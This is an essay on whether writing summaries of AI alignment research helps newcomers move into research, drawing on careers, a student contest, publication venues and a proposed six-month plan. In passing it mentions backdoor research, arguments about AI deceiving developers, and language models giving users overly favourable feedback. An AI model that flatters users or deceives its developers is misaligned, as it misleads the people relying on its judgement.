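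They also expected typecasting to help less where credentials show ability. Strangers can already infer from Ruth's university and referee that she is probably competent, so she can try several things without seeming unfocused. Agnes has more to gain from becoming known for one thing, and the benefit lasts longer, so she is also more likely to be stuck with it when she wants to change.

The analogy to typecasting fails if researchers see explaining as a step toward doing research. Zuckerman and colleagues give the example of a restaurant owner who considers a pastry chef for head chef because people in the trade regard one job as preparation for the other. Wentworth hoped alignment researchers would come to see distillers this way. A reputation for good distillations is a recommendation if mentors share that view, but it is closer to typecasting if they see distillers as people who weren't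 good enough for research, as at least one commenter did.

*Typecasting and Generalism in Firm and Market* (Zuckerman, 2005) compared film careers inside firms with those on the open market, and its results suggest that typecasting matters about as much in both. The same may be true of employed and independent distillers. Independent workers have more control over their assignments, but an employer has more reason to try out someone already on the payroll in a new role. A research group that never gives its writers other kinds of work would lose that advantage.

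### A test for alignment

An alignment programme could copy the Detroit study at fairly low cost if it had more good applicants than research places and couldn't rank those near the borderline. It could draw lots to offer some of this group a mentored research project and others summary work, and turn the rest away, as it would have to do anyway. Three years later, it could check who was doing original research. The programme could then estimate the effect of summary work against both a mentored project and no entry. Adding a group who repeat published experiments would cover the remaining comparison.

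Some people the programme rejects will write distillations anyway, because anyone can post one on a forum. The two groups would then differ less than intended, so the study would tend to underestimate any effect of summary work.

Rotating newcomers among mentors who assign different amounts of summary work would be less convincing, though it might seem easier. The Detroit contractors did little for their clients apart from finding them jobs, so Autor and Houseman could reasonably attribute the later differences to those jobs. Mentors also teach newcomers, introduce them to colleagues and write their references. If mentors who ask for many write-ups are also busier or less generous, the newcomers they supervise may do badly for that reason.

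The larger obstacle is that the comparison needs many people. By the usual calculation, a programme would need about 80 newcomers in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 40 and 20 per cent, and about 290 in each to detect a difference between 30 and 20 per cent. A small programme would have to pool several years of intakes, or join with other programmes and agree beforehand on what counts as original research.

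## What happened to newcomers who entered alignment by explaining

There is no randomised trial, so the field's own evidence consists of a few careers, one student contest and some forum posts. It overrepresents people who became researchers, because they have publications, while people who gave up usually left no trace. A few successes can disprove the claim that explaining always confines newcomers, but Agnes can't use them to estimate her own chance of success.

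### Mark Xu and Rob Miles

Mark Xu, Wentworth's example of an adjunct distiller, had moved into research before Wentworth wrote about him. In 2020 Xu published explanations of ideas from Christiano and Hubinger. By December 2021, four months before Wentworth's call appeared, Xu was at Christiano's new Alignment Research Center and had written a research report with Christiano and Ajeya Cotra. The report was about how to train an AI system to tell people what it knows when they can't check the answer themselves. Xu was still publishing theoretical work in 2024, including a paper on hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a model.

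Xu had explained the ideas of someone who could then give him research to do, so his position resembled that of British researchers whose fixed-term contracts served as probation. A newcomer who distils the same posts at home gets similar practice, but nobody who could offer her a place is watching. Xu may also have been good enough to become a researcher without writing any explanations.

Xu's reputation changed more slowly than his work. Wentworth still presented him as a distiller in April 2022, and a commenter on that spring's student contest listed him with Rob Miles among "current distillers". The delay did Xu no harm because the people he worked with knew what he could do, but it could matter more to a newcomer who depends on strangers for her next project.

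Miles made explaining his work. In *Call For Distillers*, Wentworth noted that Miles aimed his videos at a somewhat more popular audience than Wentworth had in mind, though researchers had found them useful too. Miles went on to found AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about the risks of AI. A person who prefers explaining and makes a career of it isn't confined, even if he would count as a failure when judged only by original research. Miles's career shows that an explainer can become well known in alignment, but it is weak evidence about adjuncts, because his name is on his videos and he has his own audience.

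### Chris Olah's way into Google

Olah, who co-wrote the essay that introduced research debt, relied less on explanatory writing to make up for missing credentials than it might seem, according to the account he gave in 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on working at top AI labs without an undergrad degree*. He has no university degree and worked at Google and OpenAI before helping to start Anthropic, another AI laboratory. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* names him beside Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models.

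Olah left university to support an acquaintance on trial over false terrorism charges. He then won a Thiel Fellowship, which gave him $100,000 to work on whatever he liked for two years. He spent about a year on 3D printing before he turned to machine learning. The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen was preparing a textbook on neural networks and ran seminars in Toronto to practise for it. Olah learned a lot of the subject there, so Nielsen's summary work helped bring him into the field.

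Nielsen then treated Olah much like a graduate student for six months or a year. Olah wrote to laboratories asking to visit, and spent about a week on an email to Yoshua Bengio, a leading researcher who was looking for doctoral students. Bengio's group accepted him, but he instead travelled between research groups giving talks on his own research, whose results he called "very modestly interesting". After one of these talks, at Google, Jeff Dean offered him an internship that lasted two years.

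Explaining became important once Olah was there. He spent much of his time writing blog posts about machine learning and trying to visualise what neural networks were doing. He described many of his early contributions as helpful illustrations of complicated ideas. He thought he might for a while have been the best in the world at combining art and machine learning, though he was not exceptional at either. The drawings also helped his own research into how these networks worked inside, which few people were then studying.

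Olah's career is better evidence for explaining alongside research than for explaining first and doing research later. He had substitutes for a degree. He thought the fellowship's greatest value was that adults who had opposed his plans accepted them once someone else had endorsed them, and he had a well-known mentor in Nielsen. The field was small and growing fast, with only about 30 people in his group at Google. When people ask him whether to go to university, he tells almost all of them to go.

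Agnes can still copy some of what he did. Olah said that 99 per cent of the unsolicited emails he receives are terrible, and that someone who has understood a researcher's papers and asks thoughtful questions can fairly easily send the best one that researcher gets that week. He recommended writing to someone a little less famous. If Agnes has just distilled that person's paper, she has already done most of the preparation.

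### From explaining to research and back

Judging by the comment, the commenter who recommended writing for one's former self followed a similar path with less help from famous institutions, beginning with unoriginal teaching material. By the time of Wentworth's call, the commenter was advising active researchers to consider pausing their own work to explain things better, and had just spent much of five months doing so.

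The commenter was satisfied, and doesn't say what else they might have done in those first months. But their account is some evidence against the idea that researchers stop explaining as they gain status. The commenter could stop doing research for five months without losing their standing as a researcher. Agnes doesn't have that standing yet, so the same five months would set her back more.

If most people who could distil well become researchers instead, as grant suggested, counting only current distillers will make the work look more confining than it is. Suppose ten people start by explaining and four become researchers within two years. Someone who then looks only at current distillers will find the six who stayed, and may conclude that nobody moves into research.

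### The student contest of 2022

The contest that EA Berkeley opened after Wentworth's call gives a slightly better sample, because the organiser published the winners' names before anyone knew what they would do next. Students had about four weeks to explain a piece of alignment research, usually one from a suggested list. The organiser awarded $9,000 in total, with $2,500 for first place, $1,250 for second, $500 each for six more entrants and $250 each for another nine.

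The organiser received 48 submissions from 26 universities, not counting revisions and duplicates. A sign-up form was filled in by 165 people. Most of the people who considered entering apparently didn't, even with money on offer, so encouraging people to distil isn't the same as pressuring them to do it.

Two judges, from a panel of five people who all worked on alignment, scored each entry. They marked depth of understanding, clarity, concision, originality of insight and accessibility. They could also add points for an unusual strength that these criteria missed, and they gave an overall rating out of ten. To correct for strict and lenient judges, the organiser divided each score by that judge's average, so a score of 50 from a judge who averaged 40 became 1.25.

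Nineteen entries scored above average with both judges. The organiser ranked these by each judge's adjusted scores, added each entry's two ranks, and gave the best prizes to the entries with the lowest totals.

The two judges seem to have agreed fairly well. Nineteen of the 48 entries got above-average ratings from both. If each judge had rated half of the entries above average and their opinions had been unrelated, that number would have been about 12. If each did rate half above average, they were on the same side of the average for about four entries in five. Luck could still have affected the results. One of the $500 prizes went to an entry that one judge had rated very highly and the other slightly below average, and the organiser later found an error in the record of the judges' scores.

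Judging finished research is noisy as well. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, Olah mentioned a test in which the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had some papers reviewed twice. A paper accepted by one set of reviewers had only a 50% chance of being accepted by the other. This is better than random selection, since the conference accepts fewer than half of its submissions, but a newcomer shouldn't read too much into one verdict on either kind of work.

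### What the contest did for those who entered

The organiser hoped to find people who would not otherwise have come into alignment, and had some success. Most of the Berkeley students who entered had had no contact with the university's effective altruism group, and one of them won $500. A couple of the newcomers later joined its summer reading groups or came to its social events. For students like these, the realistic alternative to summary work was probably not entering the field at all, and summary work looks best when compared with that alternative.

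Winning also made some of them easier to recommend. People asked the organiser for the winners' details to invite them to events. Others wanted the names of promising students to mentor, and the organiser now had evidence to support a recommendation. This was a much smaller version of the outside endorsement that Olah valued in his fellowship.

Adam Khoja of Berkeley won first prize for explaining Wentworth's own research programme on selection theorems, which concern the kinds of agent that selection pressures such as evolution or training tend to produce. After asking Wentworth for feedback, the organiser reported that Khoja was at about the right level for SERI MATS, as the Stanford programme was then known. This is some evidence that a distillation can show who is ready for research training, but it is one judgement about the best of 48 entries, and Wentworth had more reason than most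 people to be interested in that piece.

Only students enrolled at a university could enter the contest, so Agnes couldn't have entered if she had already graduated. A commenter asked whether it could include self-taught people and independent machine-learning researchers. The organiser declined, explaining that the contest was meant to build up university groups.

Students from famous universities also did well. Of the eight top prize-winners, three were at Berkeley, two at Harvard, and one each at Cambridge, Edinburgh and Louisiana State. Berkeley students submitted only five of the 48 entries, and three of those reached the top eight, compared with five of the other 43. That would happen by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. But people tend to notice this sort of pattern after seeing the results, and it has several possible innocent explanations, such as Berkeley students having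 more people nearby to discuss alignment with.

### Where the winners went

At least three of the eight later published research on AI safety. In 2024, Khoja and researchers at the Center for AI Safety published a study of whether safety benchmarks measure anything apart from a model's general ability. Gabriel Wu of Harvard, who had won second prize for explaining a paper on tricking image classifiers, later worked with the Alignment Research Center, where Xu had also gone. In 2024, Wu and Jacob Hilton published methods for estimating how likely a language model is to produce very rare outputs.

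Callum McDougall of Cambridge, one of the $500 winners, led a 2023 study of how one small component of a language model works, and later joined Google DeepMind as an interpretability researcher. He also founded ARENA, a course in technical skills for safety research, and wrote much of its teaching material. Like Olah, he has combined explaining with research.

These careers are hard to reconcile with a strong version of premise 4. If writing a distillation seriously damaged a newcomer's prospects, it would be surprising for three of the eight winners to have become researchers. All three had written at least one distillation by the summer of 2022, and within about two years each had produced results of his own.

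The other five have not necessarily failed. A student who entered an undergraduate essay contest for the prize may have wanted to be a doctor or a chemist. Others may have moved into policy or joined a company that publishes nothing, so three is a minimum.

The contest can't be credited with all three careers either. The judges picked these students because they already understood the research well, and being at Berkeley, Harvard or Cambridge would have helped their careers anyway. Finding out whether the prizes helped would require comparing the winners with entrants who narrowly missed one. Harrison Gietz, the winner from Louisiana State, was probably in a position closer to Agnes's than the Harvard winners were, but it would take many more cases like his to show how much writing a distillation helps someone without ties to a famous university.

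### When readers stop opening distillations

Xu wrote his explanations before the wave of contests and courses, when good ones were rarer. A later reviewer of Wentworth's call had come to flinch at the word "distillation" in a title because of weak pieces by beginners. The reviewer still thought it reasonable for learners to write such pieces, and thought they might have recommended this in the past.

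Such wariness hurts newcomers who rely on a distillation to show what they can do. Suppose a mentor takes 20 minutes to read a distillation, and a good one reveals a promising newcomer, which is worth an hour of his time. Reading them is worthwhile if more than a third are good. At first, ten appear each month and five are good, so each is worth 30 minutes to him on average. Then 20 beginners take up the advice to distil, and two of them do it well. Now seven out of 30 are good and each is worth only 14 minutes on average, so he stops reading them.

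All seven good writers lose their reader, including the five whose work was already there. None of the beginners acted foolishly, since each learned something by writing. Ruth would suffer less, because her referee can send her distillation with a note to the mentor, who will probably read it. Agnes can attract him only with her title, which now puts him off.

How much this matters depends on how quickly a reader can recognise good work. Wentworth expected great explainers to be unusually easy to identify, because their work is public and even people with less expertise can judge it. The main trap he saw was the illusion of transparency, in which a person wrongly believes that an idea has come across. He also came to endorse a criticism of his own call, that it had taken little effort to write but hadn't dealt with the main obstacle to getting more good distillations.

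A commenter on the contest was more worried, suspecting that a distillation could easily look good but contain subtle misunderstandings that only someone in the field would catch. Both can be right, since readers can judge whether an explanation is clear without the expertise needed to check whether it is correct. A mentor who is already tired of distillations is unlikely to check a stranger's for errors. The contest avoided this problem by recruiting judges who agreed to read every entry assigned to them.

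Another commenter thought distilling could harm a writer's reputation even when the piece was good. This person had rewritten a chapter of a handbook on the biology of ageing in livelier language, with more examples and full credit to its author. The commenter feared that academics would regard such a piece as lazy or close to plagiarism, much as people might think of an artist who exhibits copies of a Van Gogh, but gave no example of anyone whose reputation had suffered this way.

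Forum readers have been willing to upvote distillations. Among the posts linking to Wentworth's call, *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures*, an illustrated introduction to a mathematical framework, had 174 points from readers' votes. A distillation of one of Hubinger's ideas, written for SERI MATS in July 2022, had 15. Votes depend on the topic and on who sees a post, but the difference suggests that labeling a post a distillation doesn't by itself determine how readers receive it.

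### What it was like to follow the advice

In *Subdivisions for Useful Distillations?*, one newcomer described starting with distillations "as was recommended and suggested". The writer wanted to communicate AI safety to ordinary people and had used analogies and jokes to explain the opening of a well-known paper by Hubinger and others. They then took part in SERI MATS workshops in Wentworth's stream and came away with basic questions about how long a distillation should be, what to cut or add, and how to tell whether it had worked.

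The account weakly supports premise 2, since a newcomer received the advice and acted on it. A forum moderator who promoted Wentworth's call said they often gave people the same message, and wanted distilling to become an established way for newcomers to start contributing. But the advice matched what this newcomer wanted to do. The difficulty was that even someone in Wentworth's stream didn't know what a good distillation looked like, and a person working alone would have had even less help.

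One forum user who distilled some of Wentworth's mathematics spent about three days on the piece, but understanding the original took only two or three hours of that. Assuming eight-hour days, about nine-tenths of the time went into the explanation. Some of that time would have deepened the writer's understanding, because finding an example tests whether one has followed an argument. The rest was practice in writing, which helps a future researcher less than spending the same days on a question of her own.

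This is only one case, and the proportions would differ for a beginner, who might need two days to understand what this person understood in a morning. It does suggest why repeating the exercise becomes less valuable. As Agnes gets better at mathematics, she will need less time to understand each paper, but she will still have to find the words, choose the examples and draw the diagrams.

A few jobs combined explaining with other work. In the discussion of Wentworth's call, a member of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, said it was hiring research assistants and fellows who would do some distillation among other things. These jobs resemble the broad junior role that served life scientists best. An assistant who spends one day a week on summaries and four on research can become known for both. Some funding was also available for explanatory work alone, and one commenter already had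 a grant to translate AI safety texts into Russian.

### Training programmes and the missing comparison

The training programmes are the most likely source of better evidence, because they know who applied and what each person worked on. MATS publishes research by people from its winter 2025 programme. In one study, researchers trained a language model to write insecure code and found that it then behaved badly on many unrelated subjects. Another paper, from May 2026, is about detecting what a model has learned from extra training.

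These papers show that people in the programme do original research, but not how they entered it. An author may have written distillations for a year before applying or come straight from a doctorate. A list of papers also leaves out people who finished the programme without publishing and those MATS rejected. To test premise 4, a programme would have to record every applicant's earlier summary work and find out what they were all doing a few years later.

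The first MATS trial has no comparison group either, because every participant had to write a distillation. The trial could show only how many participants moved on to research, and Hubinger chose them for being good.

### People who felt shut out

The absence of angry posts is poor evidence that no junior researchers are stuck writing up their mentors' ideas. A researcher's mentor may be her only referee, and in a small field other people would easily guess whom she was complaining about. Someone who gave up altogether may no longer read the forums. Private interviews with former participants would be better evidence.

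*Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a first-hand account prompted by *Research Debt*, describes a different kind of exclusion, in academia. Its author left academia feeling that they were bad at research. They had wanted to go back and forth over ideas that people already knew, which academia clearly wasn't going to offer. A career in distillation would have been a reasonably close fit, and the author expected that they would have coped and succeeded in it.

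The author admitted that this enthusiasm was mostly self-interest. Still, the account complicates the worry about confinement, since the author wanted to do the work that supposedly holds people back and left because it offered no career. The author also thought that revisiting familiar ideas could lead to original research. Steering someone like that away from explaining could do more harm than steering them toward it.

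## Ways to organise summary work so that it leads to research

People who agree that endless summary work can hold a newcomer back disagree about the remedy. Some would keep the work short and tie it to a next step. Others would raise its status until explaining is a career worth staying in. A third group would skip summary work and start newcomers on small research projects. Nobody has run a trial comparing these approaches, so the case for each rests mostly on mentors' experience.

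### Shorten it, honour it or skip it

A short spell of summary work takes little of a newcomer's time, about sixty hours in the Stanford trial. It also lets a mentor consider more people, since a mentor with forty applicants and four places can't try them all on research but can read forty summaries. The arrangement fails if the summary work isn't followed by a research project.

Raising the status of explaining would help people who want to keep doing it. In *Research Debt*, Olah and Carter described the distiller as a role that a healthy research community needs, alongside the theoretician, the experimentalist and the research engineer. Wentworth expected people who specialise in distilling long term to become better at it than those who do it briefly. If every good explainer leaves for research after one or two pieces, beginners will always write most of the explanations, and readers will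 keep finding them weak.

Olah and Carter's own journal shows how hard this is. *Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025) reports that Distill stopped publishing in 2021 after five years, largely because of burnout, and that nothing has replaced it. Each article needed a subject specialist, a visualisation expert and a web developer. Lack of recognition was not the only problem, since Distill gave its articles permanent identifiers, as other journals do. Oderinwale proposes reusable templates, grants for explanatory work, and citation measures that compare explanations with other explanations.

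An interpretability researcher who supervises newcomers through MATS has made the fullest recent case for skipping summaries. In a September 2025 guide, he told beginners to spend at most a month, or about 200 hours, on the basics, and to write code throughout. He then recommended two to four weeks of throwaway projects lasting one to five days each. After that, beginners should work in sprints of one to two weeks, dropping the project at the end of each sprint unless it looks promising.

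He orders the skills by how fast a learner gets feedback on them. An experiment can show within minutes that an idea was wrong, but it may take months to find out whether a research question was worth asking. So beginners should learn to run and interpret experiments first, and take their questions from a mentor or from a published paper they can extend slightly. He says beginners often make the mistake of reading papers for months before writing any code, and a newcomer who spends her first season summarising comes close to doing the same.

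His own selection process follows the same idea. In autumn 2025 he planned to take about 32 candidates through five weeks of trial work. They would spend three weeks preparing part-time, partly through small projects, and then two weeks doing full-time research in pairs. He would choose mainly on the research. His ideal application taught him something new. The Stanford trial four years earlier had used a distillation as its test.

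This advice suits some parts of alignment better than others. The mentor thinks interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone, because it needs little computing power and gives quick results. Someone studying a long conceptual argument about how an AI system might deceive its developers can't learn in an afternoon that her idea fails. Her fastest feedback may come from explaining the argument and hearing its author's objections.

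He still wants newcomers to write explanations, but later, and of their own results. He tells them to publish what they find, calls public research their best credential whatever their university, and says that people often first understand a project when they write it up.

Agnes should therefore probably start with small experiments if her subject allows them. If it doesn't, or if she wants to reach one particular researcher, a summary makes more sense. She should consider a career in explaining only if she finds she prefers it, because few employers offer such jobs yet.

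### Five terms to settle in advance

A newcomer who takes on summary work for a mentor can ask for terms that make it more likely to lead to research. Each term addresses a different reason why such work can fail to do so, and each has a drawback for someone.

**A fixed end date** addresses two problems. Each summary teaches the writer less than the one before, and the mentor tends to ask whoever wrote the last one. The apprentice at the wrapping machine had no such date. Agnes and her mentor could agree that the work stops after two pieces unless both choose to continue. If they stop, he loses a writer just as she becomes quick and has to train another, and she may not yet have written anything very good.

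**Named authorship** lets strangers see that Agnes contributed to the work. A small group could borrow the standard used by the journal Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR). TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* require every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, helped to draft or revise the paper, and accepted full responsibility for its content. Everyone who meets these conditions must be listed. A mentor who followed this rule could not leave out a student who had supplied half the argument, but a student who had only improved his sentences would not qualify. Agnes therefore needs to contribute to the thinking before she can be named as an author. As an author, she can refuse to put her name to a claim she doubts, which gives her mentor less control, but her own mistakes also stay on her record.

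**Regular contact with the researcher** gives Agnes the knowledge he hasn't written down, such as why he abandoned an idea. Meeting for half an hour a week for six weeks would take three hours of his time. The interpretability mentor was surprised by how much difference a weekly meeting made to the people he supervised. He also recommends that they regularly repeat his views back to him in their own words and ask him to correct them. This kind of summary takes two minutes and produces no document, but it may teach more about a researcher's judgement than a polished post does. The drawback for Agnes is that she shows her misunderstandings to the person who will write her reference.

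**A required list of errors and open questions** gives a junior researcher practice that ordinary summaries don't. One forum writer distinguished between making research simpler and re-examining it from a new angle, and expected the re-examination to end in a set of open questions. With every write-up, a mentor could ask for a step she can't justify, a case the result doesn't cover, and a test that might settle one of them. This might take her a few more days. The mentor has to answer the list, though many of the supposed errors will be her misreadings. If the paper is his, he must also be willing to hear that a beginner has found a flaw in it.

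**A promised follow-on project** takes more of a mentor's time than any other term. If he spends three hours on each summary writer and twelve on each small project, giving all three writers a project will take 45 hours. Promising a project only to the best of the three will take 21 hours, but the other two will get nothing further from him after writing their summaries. This makes the summary a selection test, which is fair if he says so at the start, as Hubinger did. The promise also needs a date, because a newcomer who is waiting for a project may turn down other offers.

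The follow-on project matters most, since the other terms only improve a job that may not lead to research. If a mentor can't promise one, the list of open questions is the best substitute. It requires little work from him, and Agnes can take her questions to somebody else or work on one alone.

### Sharing out the write-ups

These terms protect individual newcomers, but a group could still give most of its summaries to the same person, as happened with dull tasks in the volunteering experiments. In a digest of those experiments, the Institute for Gender and the Economy recommends that managers assign such tasks instead of asking for volunteers, and recognise the work in annual performance reviews.

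Assigning tasks helps only if the mentor follows a rule. A mentor who gives each write-up to whoever seems likely to do it most cheerfully will keep choosing Agnes. If people take turns, neither his expectations nor her willingness affects who is chosen.

Suppose a group needs twelve write-ups a year, and Agnes does eight and Ruth four. If they took turns, each would do six. At a week per write-up, Agnes would gain two weeks for research and Ruth would lose two from her experiment. The mentor may also get worse write-ups, because Ruth has had less practice and may resent the job. He could allow swaps, but if Ruth always has a deadline and Agnes always agrees to help, Agnes will end up doing most of the write-ups again. Agnes should therefore get something she wants in return for a swap, such as two days of Ruth's help with an experiment.

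Rewards can make people want to do summary work, and so can learning from it. But Agnes needs a reward she can use when she applies elsewhere. A named post or a sentence in a reference might help, but praise at a group meeting won't. Generous rewards can also keep her explaining for longer than she meant to, so they work best with an end date.

Universities have tested a combination of such measures. *Undoing disparities in faculty workloads* (O'Meara, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of a four-part programme over 18 months. According to the University of Maryland's *Undoing Disparities*, it ran in 17 departments of science, mathematics and related subjects. *Equity-Minded Faculty Workloads*, a later report on a wider project with 51 departments and academic units, lists the four parts: training about unequal workloads, a "dashboard" showing what work each person does,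 a plan for dividing work more fairly, and coaching on time management.

Staff in the participating departments were more likely than those in the control departments to call the distribution of teaching and service work fair, and to report speaking up more for themselves. But O'Meara and colleagues relied on self-reports, and staff who have spent 18 months discussing fairness may judge their department more kindly even if nobody's hours have changed. The departments also received all parts of the programme together, so the trial can't show whether the dashboard would have worked alone.

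Still, the dashboard is the easiest part for a small research group to copy. *Ten simple rules for faculty members building just and equitable environments* (2025) recommends making dashboards visible to the whole department, and notes that they make it easier to recognise service work in promotion decisions. It also warns that the first look can lead to uncomfortable conversations. For Agnes's group, a shared list would be enough, showing whom the mentor asked to do each write-up, who declined and who wrote it. The mentor can fill it in within a minute, and after six months he can see a pattern he would otherwise have missed.

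### Venues that credit explanation

Three venues now offer formal credit for at least some explanatory work. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a major machine-learning conference, has a track for blog posts. Its *Call For Blogposts* for 2026 invited posts that review past work, develop new intuitions about it or point out its shortcomings, as well as posts about ideas that didn't work. Accepted authors could present a poster at the conference. The organisers said they did not want heavily engineered posts, citing as an example the hundred or more hours that Distill's guidelines mentioned as a standard.

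That makes the track much more realistic for a beginner than Distill was. In 2025, ICLR reviewers judged posts on how clearly they taught the subject, on new theoretical or practical insight, and on any experiments the author had repeated or extended. For 2026, authors had to remove their names for the review, so a reviewer should usually not have known whether a post came from Ruth or Agnes. However, ICLR's *A more open process* explains that posts went up on a public website and that a determined reviewer could find the author in the page's editing history.

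The rules do bar writers from using a post to advertise their own or their laboratory's past publications, and require them to declare whether they share an institution with the paper's authors or have recently worked with them. Agnes would have nothing to declare if she explained a stranger's paper, but the track is probably closed to her if she works in her mentor's laboratory and writes up his results. This makes the track least accessible to adjunct distillers, who most need outside credit.

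TMLR publishes surveys that "draw new connections, highlight trends, and suggest new problems". It judges papers on whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some of its readers would be interested, and it accepts papers of modest significance. Editors can add a Survey Certification to an exceptionally thorough or insightful survey, and a Reproducibility Certification to a paper that repeats earlier work and adds something substantial. In January, TMLR announced a Survey Certification for a systematic review (TMLR, 2026).

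A Survey Certification doesn't by itself qualify a paper for the track in which TMLR authors present at major conferences. The editors award separate certifications for that. According to TMLR, the median wait for a decision on papers over 12 pages was 113 days in 2024. But acceptance would satisfy arXiv's peer-review requirement, so Agnes could then post her survey there too.

The newest venue, the Alignment Journal, is specific to the field. It announced its editors and scope in 2026, began by inviting selected papers, and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Its editors don't require strict novelty and will accept "insightful translational and synthesis work" if it is correct, adds insight and is the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. They will reject surveys "without deep synthesis" before review. They also want more negative results,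 including refutations of published work, so a newcomer's list of errors in published papers could become a paper. The journal normally requires a preprint but makes exceptions for types of paper that the usual repository doesn't allow, which could help people who write surveys.

The Alignment Journal also plans to pay reviewers for a kind of summary. With each accepted paper, it will publish a "reviewer abstract" of one to three paragraphs, in which a reviewer explains what the paper does, where it is weak and who should read it. Reviewers may sign their abstracts. In a trial at a 2025 conference, the organisers offered $100 for each abstract on top of $200 to $400 for the review, and found very little of the conflict between authors and reviewers that they had feared. They tentatively plan to offer a $300 bonus at the journal.

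Here, unlike in ghostwritten peer review, the person who does the reading gets both the money and the credit. The editors choose reviewers for their expertise, so few newcomers will qualify at first, though anyone can nominate themselves to review a particular paper. The editors think it would be bad for researchers to review full-time, and suggest they spend up to a quarter of their time on it. A similar limit would be sensible for junior researchers who write summaries.

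All three venues reward explanation that includes a judgement. Even ICLR, which counts good teaching, asks for some new insight or test. None offers much to someone who only restates a paper clearly, so Olah and Carter's hope that the field would honour explaining for its own sake remains mostly unmet. This matters less for someone who wants to move on to research, because making the judgement also prepares her for it.

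### When a machine can write the summary

A newcomer can now get a readable summary of a paper from an AI system in a minute. If she publishes it, she learns about as much as she would from reading somebody else's summary. Such summaries are also less useful than they once were, because readers can ask for their own. Mentors may therefore want fewer routine write-ups, which would free some junior researchers from writing them but also remove an easy way into the field.

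A junior researcher can still learn as much from some parts of summary work as she could before language models. She has to try to explain an argument herself to find out where she doesn't understand it. One interpretability mentor suggests that the learner describe a technique in her own words, give a model a good survey of the subject, and ask what her description has missed. She should tell the model that somebody else wrote the description, since models tend to give users overly favourable feedback. Inventing an example, repeating a calculation and looking for a case where the result fails are also still good practice, provided that she tries them herself before asking the model.

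A good summary is weaker evidence of its writer's ability now that AI systems write well. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of strong newcomers and 20 per cent of weak ones could produce a good summary before then. If a mentor saw equal numbers of both, the writer of a good summary had an 80 per cent chance of being strong. If 95 per cent of the strong and 85 per cent of the weak can produce one now, that chance falls to 53 per cent. If the mentor then talks to each writer for ten minutes, and 80 per cent of the strong but only 20 per cent of the weak can defend what they wrote, the chance for those who pass rises to about 82 per cent.

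A conversation can restore most of what the text no longer shows, but it is hard for Agnes to get one. A mentor who can't tell from the writing whom to call will be tempted to call people who have a referee. She can improve her chances by including things that are harder to fake, such as code that reproduces one of the paper's results, a worked counterexample to a claim, or an exchange with the paper's author.

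Something similar has already happened to research papers. In *An Analysis of AI-Generated Content*, Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee (2026) studied submissions to an interpretability workshop they had helped to run. Submissions rose from 143 in 2024 to 801 in 2026, and the share with a single author rose from 9 to 24 per cent. They ran an AI-text detector on every paper. Reviewers accepted heavily flagged papers far less often than the others. The detector flagged less than a quarter of the text in more than 90 per cent of the papers that the organisers singled out as best.

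The detector measures style, so it may not distinguish a careful researcher who lets a model polish her English from someone who let a model do everything. The low acceptance rate doesn't show that AI help makes a paper worse. But single-author papers were flagged more often than average, and a newcomer without contacts usually writes alone. Reviewers now receive Agnes's work alongside many papers they have learned to distrust.

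The study also gives a reason to keep people involved in checking. Twenty-four heavily AI-written papers had each received at least one clearly human review and one clearly machine-written review, and the machine-written reviews scored them 1.38 points higher on average. People who hand their reviewing to a model may be less careful in general, and these were reviews of research, not of summaries. Even so, a newcomer shouldn't rely on one model to catch another's mistakes.

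The junior researcher has to check for herself that each claim appears in the source, that the summary hasn't dropped a condition or made a cautious finding sound certain, and that the references exist. For its 2026 conference, ICLR held authors responsible for everything a model wrote for them, and rejected papers with invented references outright. A faithful summary can still repeat the source's mistakes, so somebody also has to check whether the paper is right.

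Demand for that kind of reading may grow. Arditi and colleagues mention that an OpenAI model found a counterexample to a long-standing conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and that mathematicians then verified the counterexample. As models produce more results, people will need to work out which are correct, why they hold and whether they matter. This is one of the harder parts of what Wentworth asked distillers to do, and few beginners can do it in their first month.

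Limits on submissions make it more important to choose well. Under ICLR's 2027 rules, a person may submit only one paper on which no author is qualified to review for the conference. One paper is enough for most beginners, but Ruth can submit more if her senior co-authors qualify. A commenter on the workshop study reported that single-author submissions to TMLR had risen thirteenfold in a year, and that the journal would now limit people who always write alone to two papers a year.

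### Six months for Agnes

The plan below assumes that Agnes has a job, can spare 15 hours a week, and wants to do research that allows small experiments. The plan covers about 390 hours. She spends at most 40 of them writing a summary, which she uses to find her first research questions.

| Weeks | What she does | What she should have by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Learns the basics by writing code, picks one recent paper, and repeats its smallest result | A working copy of the result, or a reason why it failed |
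| 5–8 | Explains the paper, with a list of doubts and open questions, and sends it to the paper's author | One public piece under her own name |
| 9–16 | Tries four of the questions for two weeks each | A page on each attempt, including the failures |
| 17–22 | Takes the most promising one further, deciding every two weeks whether to go on | One result of her own, positive or negative |
| 23–26 | Writes up the result and applies to mentors, programmes and funders | A public claim with evidence, and several applications |

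She should choose a paper by someone who has time to answer, as Olah advised, and draft her explanation before she shows it to a model. Each two-week attempt takes about 30 hours, which is within the range the interpretability mentor recommends for throwaway projects. If she prefers conceptual work, she can replace the experiments with attempts to break an argument or extend it to a new case, but she should first find somebody who can tell her whether she has succeeded.

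If a mentor takes her on partway through, she can keep the same calendar and ask for the terms above: two write-ups at most, her name on them, a weekly conversation, and a project of her own by week 9. She should also get to know a second researcher who has read her work. Otherwise she will depend on the mentor's reference and find it hard to leave the mentor.

At two months, the clearest warning is that the junior researcher has nothing public under her own name. Another is that her list of questions contains only requests for clarification, which means she has followed the paper without testing its claims. One unanswered email means little, but if five researchers have ignored her, she should ask a peer whether the piece is good before emailing a sixth. If her mentor has asked for a third write-up and still can't name a project, she should remind him of what they agreed and ask when she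 will get one.

By four months, she should have tried at least one thing whose outcome she didn't know beforehand. If she hasn't, the summaries have displaced the research, whatever the reason. Other bad signs are that her mentor has postponed her project twice, that he has given one to somebody who arrived later, or that people contact her only when they want something explained. In any of these cases, she should stop taking write-ups, even if she enjoys the praise, and spend the remaining two months on the best question on her own list. She doesn't need his permission for that, and a small finished result will give the next mentor a better reason to take her than another summary would.
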